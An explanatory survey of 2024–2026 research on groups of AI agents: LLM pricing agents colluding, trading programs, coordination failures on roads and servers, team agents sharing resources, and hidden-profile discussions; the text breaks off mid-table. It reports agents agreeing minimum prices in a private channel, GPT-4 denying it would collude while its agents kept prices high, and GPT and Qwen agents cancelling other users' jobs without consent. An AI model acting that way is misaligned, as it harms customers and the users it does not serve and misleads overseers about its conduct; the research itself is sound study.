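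Some economists suspected that the programs had stopped exploring too soon. The programs also needed long, costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit, so it was doubtful that many firms would use them. Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and the agents could not message each other.

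The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the prompt, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One version included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's, although neither prompt called for anything improper.

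The agents kept written plans, some of which warned against price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether these warnings affected prices by rewinding the runs and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

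These results do not hold for every model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies, set to use little or no reasoning. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano agents captured none of it because they priced too high, rather than because they competed. Their average price of $2.62 was well above the monopoly price of $2.05 and drove customers away.

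Some of the high prices look more like inertia than strategy. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly $3.00 (a later section discusses such similarity between agents), and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. In those runs, the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, while their notes described a stable, cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. In theory, the threat of such punishment sustains high prices. That threat was mostly missing here, so a more aggressive rival could have taken their customers at little risk.

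### A private channel and a public list

Sellers in real markets can often communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes Bertrand games with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and each paying a wholesale price of 10. Given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

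When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price. But competition keeps that price close to the wholesale price, so the size of the margin distinguishes collusion from competition.

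Public prices can make a market more competitive, but they can also help sellers keep prices high. In Smith's classroom markets, they helped traders find the competitive price. On a listings board, they also let sellers spot an undercut immediately, which is the case of ρ = 1 in the formula above. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two AI sellers, the average price fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the competitive level. A market can't hide prices from everybody, though, because customers need to compare them.

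### Speculators who hold back

In financial markets, collusion can directly reduce the information in prices. For example, three speculators might learn that a share trading at £100 is really worth £110. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by £1, and all of them pay the final price. If each speculator buys the amount that is most profitable given what the others buy, each takes 2,500 shares. The price rises to £107.50, and they make £18,750 between them. If they collude to buy 5,000 shares in total, the price rises only to £105 and they make £25,000. The price then reflects half of what they know, instead of three-quarters.

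A trader in Galanis's prediction markets had no such reason to buy fewer shares in a single trade, because buying one more share did not raise the price of the shares already bought.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market with Q-learning programs as the speculators. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously on their private information and earned more than they would have by competing. This happened in two ways, which the researchers call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

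In the first, the programs trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately in response to news. After a large move, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while. This works only if prices reveal enough about the programs' trades, so it requires little random trading by others and many investors who ignore news. The programs use prices to enforce cautious trading, which makes prices less informative.

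The second way arises from a mistake in learning and involves no policing. Random trading by others sometimes makes a program's aggressive trade lose money. The program then treats that kind of trade as unprofitable and rarely tries it again, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade too cautiously, and each profits from the others' caution.

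Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion because the word means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny that there was one. The objection is strongest for the second mechanism, where nobody rewards or punishes anyone. A speculator with a better learning method could break that pattern by trading more. But other investors face the same uninformative prices whatever the behaviour is called.

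Later work let the programs plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies markets in which some investors buy because the price has risen. Informed speculators can buy together, let these investors push the price up further, and then sell to them. This pushes the price away from the asset's true value, whereas cautious trading leaves it short of that value. The scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, defectors are hard to punish. Programs with planning modules still discovered the scheme in simulations, without communicating. When many investors followed the trend, the programs made the market considerably more fragile.

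Neither set of simulations used language models as traders, so both show what profit-seeking programs can learn rather than what today's AI agents do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) raises the possibility that, even without collusion, people may be unable to tell what a price change means if they cannot understand how AI agents decide to trade.

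### From the laboratory to real markets

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile in real markets because sellers use different software and have different aims. Two patient DeepSeek agents, which put a weight of 0.95 on the next round, kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of the two put weight only on the current round, the premium fell to 10 per cent. Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program lowered it to between 2 and 8 per cent, but pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21 per cent.

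Lee found that mixing models does not by itself lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92 per cent of the extra profit from collusion, more than markets with only Gemini or only Claude agents. Markets with one agent from each of the four companies captured only 2 per cent, but the drop is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The drop may also be due more to GPT-5 nano than to the variety of models, since markets that included GPT-5 nano rarely settled on a price.

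Adding competitors is the traditional remedy for high prices. Keppo and colleagues ran markets with two to five sellers and reported that prices were 11 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers and 3 per cent above it with five. But they measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so both percentages are too low. The table compares their prices with the competitive and monopoly prices calculated from the market's demand formula for each number of sellers.

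| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the way to monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

Adding a fourth and a fifth seller helped buyers, but the five agents were still charging at least 15 per cent more than the competitive price on average when the runs ended, even though they never settled on a common price. Impatience probably does not explain why collusion weakened, because a weight of 0.95 on future profits would be enough to sustain collusion among twenty sellers in the Bertrand game. With more sellers, the agents seem to have had more trouble finding a common price and sticking to it.

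The number of sellers was fixed from the start, as in the experiments by Lee and by Fish and colleagues, so this is not quite a test of what happens when a new seller enters. A newcomer attracted by high prices might undercut everyone, especially if the existing sellers seldom respond. It might equally rent a similar pricing agent and keep its price a few cents below theirs. AI sellers can compete fiercely, as the firms in *Agent Bazaar* did when they undercut one another into bankruptcy.

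The experiments do not show how long collusion would last. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee found little difference between 200 and 300 rounds, but costs and demand never changed in these markets. Colluding sellers in real markets have to find a new common price whenever their costs change, and at each adjustment one of them could undercut or misread the others.

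Instructing AI sellers not to collude reduced collusion in one study but not in another. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarises, found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion in a different market, while outside enforcement did. Sellers may have little reason to include such a prohibition, and regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

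Reading the agents' instructions would not be enough to predict whether they will keep prices high, because the outcome also depends on what information they receive and how they set prices. In markets with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose one price each round. Other agents received summaries instead and decided only every 25 rounds how often to charge each price. When these agents played against each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

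Most field evidence comes from older software. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations with a single local rival and found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the laboratory results are relevant to real markets, but it does not show how large the effect of language-model agents would be.

### Matching prices without an agreement

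Lee notes that competition law generally prohibits coordinated pricing only if the sellers have agreed to it, and Dou and colleagues add that enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent. Anthropic's agents negotiated minimum prices in a private channel, which would leave evidence of that kind, though a court would still have to decide whether an agreement between agents binds the firms that use them. Sellers who only watch a public board and match each other's prices are mostly not breaking the law, even if customers pay as much as they would under an agreement.

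In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a senior criminal-enforcement official at the US Department of Justice nevertheless warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The official was discussing whether companies understand their own pricing technology, and a speech does not make matching prices illegal. Asking a model whether it would collude is also an unreliable check. GPT-4 replied to the researchers that it would not help a merchant collude, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

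Enforcers can also act against information sharing that makes collusion easier. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Department of Justice did this in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Punishing the seller that leads prices upwards would be less effective. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did the most to keep prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that charged slightly less. A fine on the leader would therefore miss the sellers that gained the most.

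## AI agents sharing roads and computing capacity

Roads, servers and clinic calendars serve a group best when its members spread out. If drivers all choose the same route, for example, they end up in a traffic jam. Agents that run on the same model may therefore be bad at sharing these resources, though they may be good at making matching choices, which can help AI sellers keep prices high.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the two skills directly. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any city, colour, letter and so on, across 12 categories. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer when each model was paired with a copy of itself.

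| Task | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Differing should be easier than matching, since two players who each pick one of the 26 letters at random will differ 25 times out of 26. The models often wrote a sensible plan, such as naming something obscure, but two copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time. Pairing different models made differing easier and matching harder, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the stronger ones were better than average at differing, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose copies gave the same answer 12 per cent of the time, but none did as well as people.

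### How a thousand agents come to agree

Very large groups of agents can settle on a common choice even when nobody asks them to. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, with half the group starting on each. One randomly chosen agent at a time then read a list of the others' labels and replied with the label it supported. The prompt did not mention agreement, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

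Most models tended to join the majority. Let m be one label's lead as a share of the group, so that a 30–20 split gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the chance that the next agent chooses the leading label is close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms line up in a magnet. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either side. A β of 3.75 reproduces how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed. At that value, the agent joins the larger side of a 30–20 split 82 per cent of the time.

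A small lead tends to grow if β is above 1, but unanimity requires a larger β. Even when everyone agrees, the next agent to choose departs from the consensus with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N choices produce about N × e^(−2β) departures. That number is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that can still agree is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models are all at least two years old, so newer ones may agree in larger groups.

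The limit may come from how agents read a long list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) finds that agents recognise a 75–25 majority at any group size but struggle more to recognise a narrow one as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had found no such problem when they simply asked models to count, and attributed the limit to the social setting in the prompt. If reading the list is the cause, showing agents the totals should remove most of the limit.

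The researchers compare these groups with informal human groups, which rarely hold together beyond a few hundred people. But people have to maintain relationships, whereas the agents only read a list of labels. The agents' task also had no right answer and nothing at stake. De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

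It can also lead a group astray. In a follow-up experiment that Dolan describes, models that judged the lengths of lines perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that others had given them. In another, a few stubborn agents brought a whole group to a view its members would not have chosen alone, and the group kept that view after those agents left. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) likewise found that interaction can magnify or overturn a model's individual preferences, and that the effect does not grow steadily with group size.

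### One warning and two roads

On two identical roads, commuters do best by splitting evenly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested whether AI agents would do so. In their game, a road that carries n of N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of the commuters take road A, that road takes 20 + 80p minutes and road B takes 20 + 80(1 − p). Weighting each time by the share of commuters who experience it gives a mean of

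p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²]

Because p² + (1 − p)² equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)², the mean travel time is

60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

The mean travel time is 60 minutes if commuters split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. Commuters who choose by tossing a coin do almost as well as a perfect planner. The share of them on one road, p, has a variance of 1/(4N), so their mean time is 60 + 40/N, or 60.8 minutes for 50 commuters.

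The researchers had 50 agents choose a road every day for 60 days. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. Each agent received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the previous five days, and a daily broadcast that was the same for all agents.

| Daily broadcast | Typical travel time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
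| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 per cent of agents used the same road day after day and left the recommended road almost empty. When explaining their choices, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each agent apparently avoided the recommended road because it expected a rush there.

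At a 47:3 split, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. A selfish driver who understood the situation would have switched, so self-interest was not the obstacle. All ten groups were still stuck even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average travel time only to 86 minutes.

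Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the typical trip took 71 minutes with no agent warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Agents that saw the travel times chose the previously emptier road about 70 per cent of the time, while warned agents chose it about 4 per cent of the time. These opposite mistakes would roughly cancel out, splitting the agents evenly between the roads, if about 30 per cent were warned (solving 0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5, where w is the share warned).

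The warning also lengthened trips with other models, but by less. It added about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model locked onto one road. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip. More reasoning evidently does not guarantee a better split, because agents that reason alike can also outguess one another in the same way.

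### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play the game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. The players' trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they were given travel times and 61.8 minutes when they were given the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen by coin toss. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

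The people did not need to be better forecasters to achieve this. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so on average they took the recommended road 51 per cent of the time. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took it less than a tenth of the time. Differences between people probably achieved much of what would otherwise require a coordinator, although the experiment did not isolate their effect.

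In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and all received the tip and warning. The table shows average travel times in minutes, with the earlier all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | none |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
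| 20 | about 96 | none | about 96 |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided, although they were poor at guessing how many agents there were. With 15 agents on one road, five people could not balance the traffic even by all taking the other, but their trip to work took little more than half as long as the agents'. If those agents had been running errands for clients, the clients would have borne nearly all the delay, which the average for the whole group does not show.

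Every agent was prompted to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing, and the game had only two roads. It still shows that when everyone in a group of similar agents receives the same plausible forecast, their reactions can make the forecast wrong and leave the group much worse off.

### Why identical agents need a tie-breaker

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, copies of it that receive the same input will all make the same choice. Language models have some randomness, so copies that read the same prompt can choose differently, though each has the same probability of choosing a given option. If one option has a probability close to 1, nearly all of them will still choose it. To spread out, the copies need either more evenly balanced probabilities or different inputs, such as a different number or role for each copy.

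In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In one controlled test, no agent running on GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 tried the server under the basic instructions. Adding a short description of how it might recover and a more detailed status report raised the share that tried it to 58 per cent for Luna and 99 per cent for Haiku.

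In the main test, nine agents each had one job left and one round in which to submit it. Server A could complete six jobs in that round and server B could complete two. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to server A. With four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose server A, which completed six jobs while three failed and server B was unused. An agent that joined eight others at server A had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at server B. Agents running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly chose server B and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

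The agents would have done better if each had chosen server A at random with a probability of 0.74. The group would then complete 7.40 jobs on average, the highest average possible when agents choose independently with the same probability. It would complete all eight only when six or seven agents chose server A, which would happen 54 per cent of the time.

The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. In one version, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in another, each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

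| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, the two versions with numbers used the same prompts and differed only in which agents shared a group. Sol sent almost the same number of requests to server A in both, 160 and 158 out of 216. In another test, Sol never chose server B when given a number below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when given a higher one. This suggests why nine agents with the same number tended to choose the same server, while nine with different numbers split between the two.

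Haiku ignored the numbers until it received a rule for using them. When told to choose server B if their number was below 0.22 and server A otherwise, Haiku and Sol agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna followed it less reliably. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem, because every agent again had the same information. The agents would complete eight jobs every time only if someone assigned them to servers, for instance by numbering them from one to nine and sending the last two to server B.

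Crowding is wasteful only when capacity is tight. When six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was a second round to finish them, server A could handle all the jobs alone, so the agents lost nothing by all choosing it.

Hayek's tin price is also a single signal that everyone receives. It divides up the tin because can-makers with a cheap substitute cut back more than those without one. If nine identical agents with identical jobs saw a single posted price for server A, they would probably all accept it or all refuse it. A price needs some variety among buyers to spread them out, and copies of one agent may not differ enough.

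### The same idea at the same time

Agents often make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game together, and 18 of them named their branch, a separate line of work on the code, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

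In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

Anthropic attributes this to agents being "low variance", meaning that they differ only in the model, the software around it and the information they have received. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others are therefore likely to make it too, much as correlated errors survive averaging. This explains the branch names better than it explains the queue, where whoever asks most often has the best chance of getting in. Quite different agents, or people with the same tools, might also have flooded the system. Ezaki and colleagues note that engineers often make programs wait for a random time before trying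 again. This spreads out requests, but an agent has a reason to retry sooner unless the system enforces the wait.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that agents working for different people often divide a shared resource badly, even though starting with different instructions should make this easier. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which users shared a budget for running AI jobs, a queue for adding code to a software release, a fully booked clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared a central coordinator acting for all the users with a team of agents that each served one user and could message the others. The table gives results for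 two models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

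Besides being a single agent, the coordinator had the advantages of receiving every user's request and having no reason to favour one user over another. Each team agent worked for its own user, while the scores measured the result for the whole group. Conflicting interests may therefore explain some of the gap, although much of what went wrong in the teams benefited nobody.

When users shared a budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. They added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

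GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. A measure of total value rewards this, though the affected users might well object.

In the release queue, a team of Opus 5 agents achieved about 97 per cent of the best possible value without a lead once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. The order gave each agent a different place in the queue, much as different numbers separated the agents at the two servers.

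The clinic agents failed mostly through poor judgement. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment, but Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, even though some agent usually had all the facts it needed to see that the case was urgent. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95 per cent, above the original coordinator's 84, when the agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The gap at the clinic was therefore not an inevitable result of using separate agents.

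Letting agents message each other did not reliably improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time without messaging and about 70 per cent with it, perhaps because the agents without messaging could still share notes on patients. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the relevant request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but the request had reached its working context by the time of the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

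## Group discussion when each agent holds different facts

Galanis's traders had a motive to withhold their facts, but the members of a hiring committee who all want the best candidate do not. Each member could share everything they know in a few sentences. Yet groups of people often fail to do this, and so do most groups of AI agents.

### A choice that every member gets wrong

The standard test is the hidden profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. Each member's facts favour a wrong option, and only the pooled facts show which option is right.

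Suppose that four people must choose between two candidates, Anna and Ben, and that every fact is a merit of equal weight.

| | Anna's merits | Ben's merits | Facts in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known to all four members | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Known to one member each | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| What each member sees | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| What the group knows together | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Each member sees five of the eight facts, three in favour of Anna and two in favour of Ben, and so prefers Anna. If the members voted immediately, they would unanimously choose the wrong candidate. Averaging their scores would not help, because they all make the same error. A member who hears one colleague's private fact sees a tie, and needs to hear a second to switch to Ben.

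Even by chance, a discussion is more likely to bring up a shared fact than a private one. If each of the four members mentions one of their five facts at random, a given shared fact has a 59 per cent chance of coming up, because any of them could mention it, and a given private fact has a 20 per cent chance. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* that people also tend to mention facts that support the option they already favour. A member who hears three colleagues praise Anna may take this as confirmation, although they are all repeating the same three facts.

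When agents exchange opinions instead of facts, their messages may contain none of the information needed to find the answer. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a customer's order and another the specifications of a product, and asked whether the two matched. When the agents reported only how likely they thought a match was, combining their reports with the correct formula gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. A final agent that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right. An agent's estimate can stay at 50 per cent whatever it has seen, like the price of the share that pays if two coins match.

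### Sixty-five hidden profiles for AI agents

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profile tasks. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and selected the other 57 from 200 drafts that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept the drafts in which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when each had only its own facts.

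In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. The shared facts favour two towns with good shelter over North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. One leader knows the river is almost level with the bridge to the first town, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, leaving North Hill, which still has a driveway. This is harder than choosing between Anna and Ben, because the third leader cannot tell that the truck matters until somebody mentions the fire.

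The benchmark also tests single agents that have all the facts, a baseline needed for a fair test. Across 15 models from 2025, these agents chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. Groups that had to pool the facts through discussion were right 30.1 per cent of the time, which is about as good as guessing, since nearly all the tasks have at least three options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 per cent in groups and 98 per cent alone with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups reached 55 per cent. Groups of GPT-5 agents with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points below a fully informed agent, and GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion.

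Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them by making each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups then scored 93 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 98 per cent, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussions, weaker groups settled on the favourite before members had shared their private facts, while the best groups remarked on what was new to them and asked for more.

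Telling agents to share their facts helped less than making them do so. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 73 per cent when fully informed. Groups scored 37 per cent when told that their information might differ and 47 per cent when told to share all of it. Longer discussions did not reliably help. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The effect of group size is uncertain, however, because each size had different tasks, with only five for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

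### When dissenters keep quiet

Sometimes an agent has the right answer and still goes along with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled how much of this a group can tolerate. Take a large group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a small minority is right. In each round, a member of the minority states the majority's answer with probability c, and in that case adopts it privately as well with probability a. Members who speak up prompt others to reconsider, though they may also change their own minds. Let γ be the average net number of people that each of them wins over. From one round to the next, the minority's size is multiplied by

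1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, or equivalently if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 0.55. If 30 per cent of dissenters keep quiet, the minority grows by 27 per cent a round and can eventually win. If 70 per cent keep quiet, it shrinks by 17 per cent a round and disappears.

In tests with nine models, the further a group's rate of silence was above this threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. Agents kept quiet less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. Silence was not the only problem. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their own answers, only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, gained more from discussion. The other three were already giving the same answers in public as in private.

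Models that reason before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, although it made poorer use of the facts once they were shared.

### An honest loner and a lying scout

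Anthropic's August 2026 study of agent groups included a hidden profile test with two options, in settings such as hiring and property buying. Groups of four agents, with the facts split among them, discussed each case and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model, chose the right option by majority about 85 per cent of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so splitting the facts reduced accuracy even for Mythos 5.

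A companion test examined the opposite error, believing too much. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but each scout saw part of the truth and their views overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

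Making agents more trusting would help with the first test and hurt with the second. Suppose a listener believes a share t of the lone reports that contradict everyone else. The listener is right with probability t when the speaker is an honest committee member with a private fact, and with probability 1 − t when the speaker is a lying scout. If the two kinds of speaker are equally common, the listener is right half the time whatever the value of t.

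Li and colleagues saw something similar when they told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31 per cent. Gemini's groups had been pooling their facts well, and the extra opposition apparently disrupted this.

To do better on both tests, a listener has to distinguish a lying scout from an agent with a private fact about Ben. The liar contradicts what other scouts have seen, while the private fact contradicts only the conclusion the others have drawn. An agent that doubted a report only when it clashed with others' observations could pass both tests, and Mythos 5's good results on both suggest that such judgement is possible. But a clever liar would then stick to claims that nobody else could check. Human institutions deal with such liars partly by penalising people with bad reputations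 and discounting testimony from interested parties. Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have an equivalent, or colleagues who remember them.

### Getting the facts out

Several changes to how agents talk have produced large gains on HiddenBench. Li and colleagues tested the first three in the table on 18 tasks, and the last is Consilience, a controller for group discussions.

| Change | Model | Ordinary discussion | With the change |
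| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone discloses everything at the start | GPT-4.1 | 4% | 93% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 98% |
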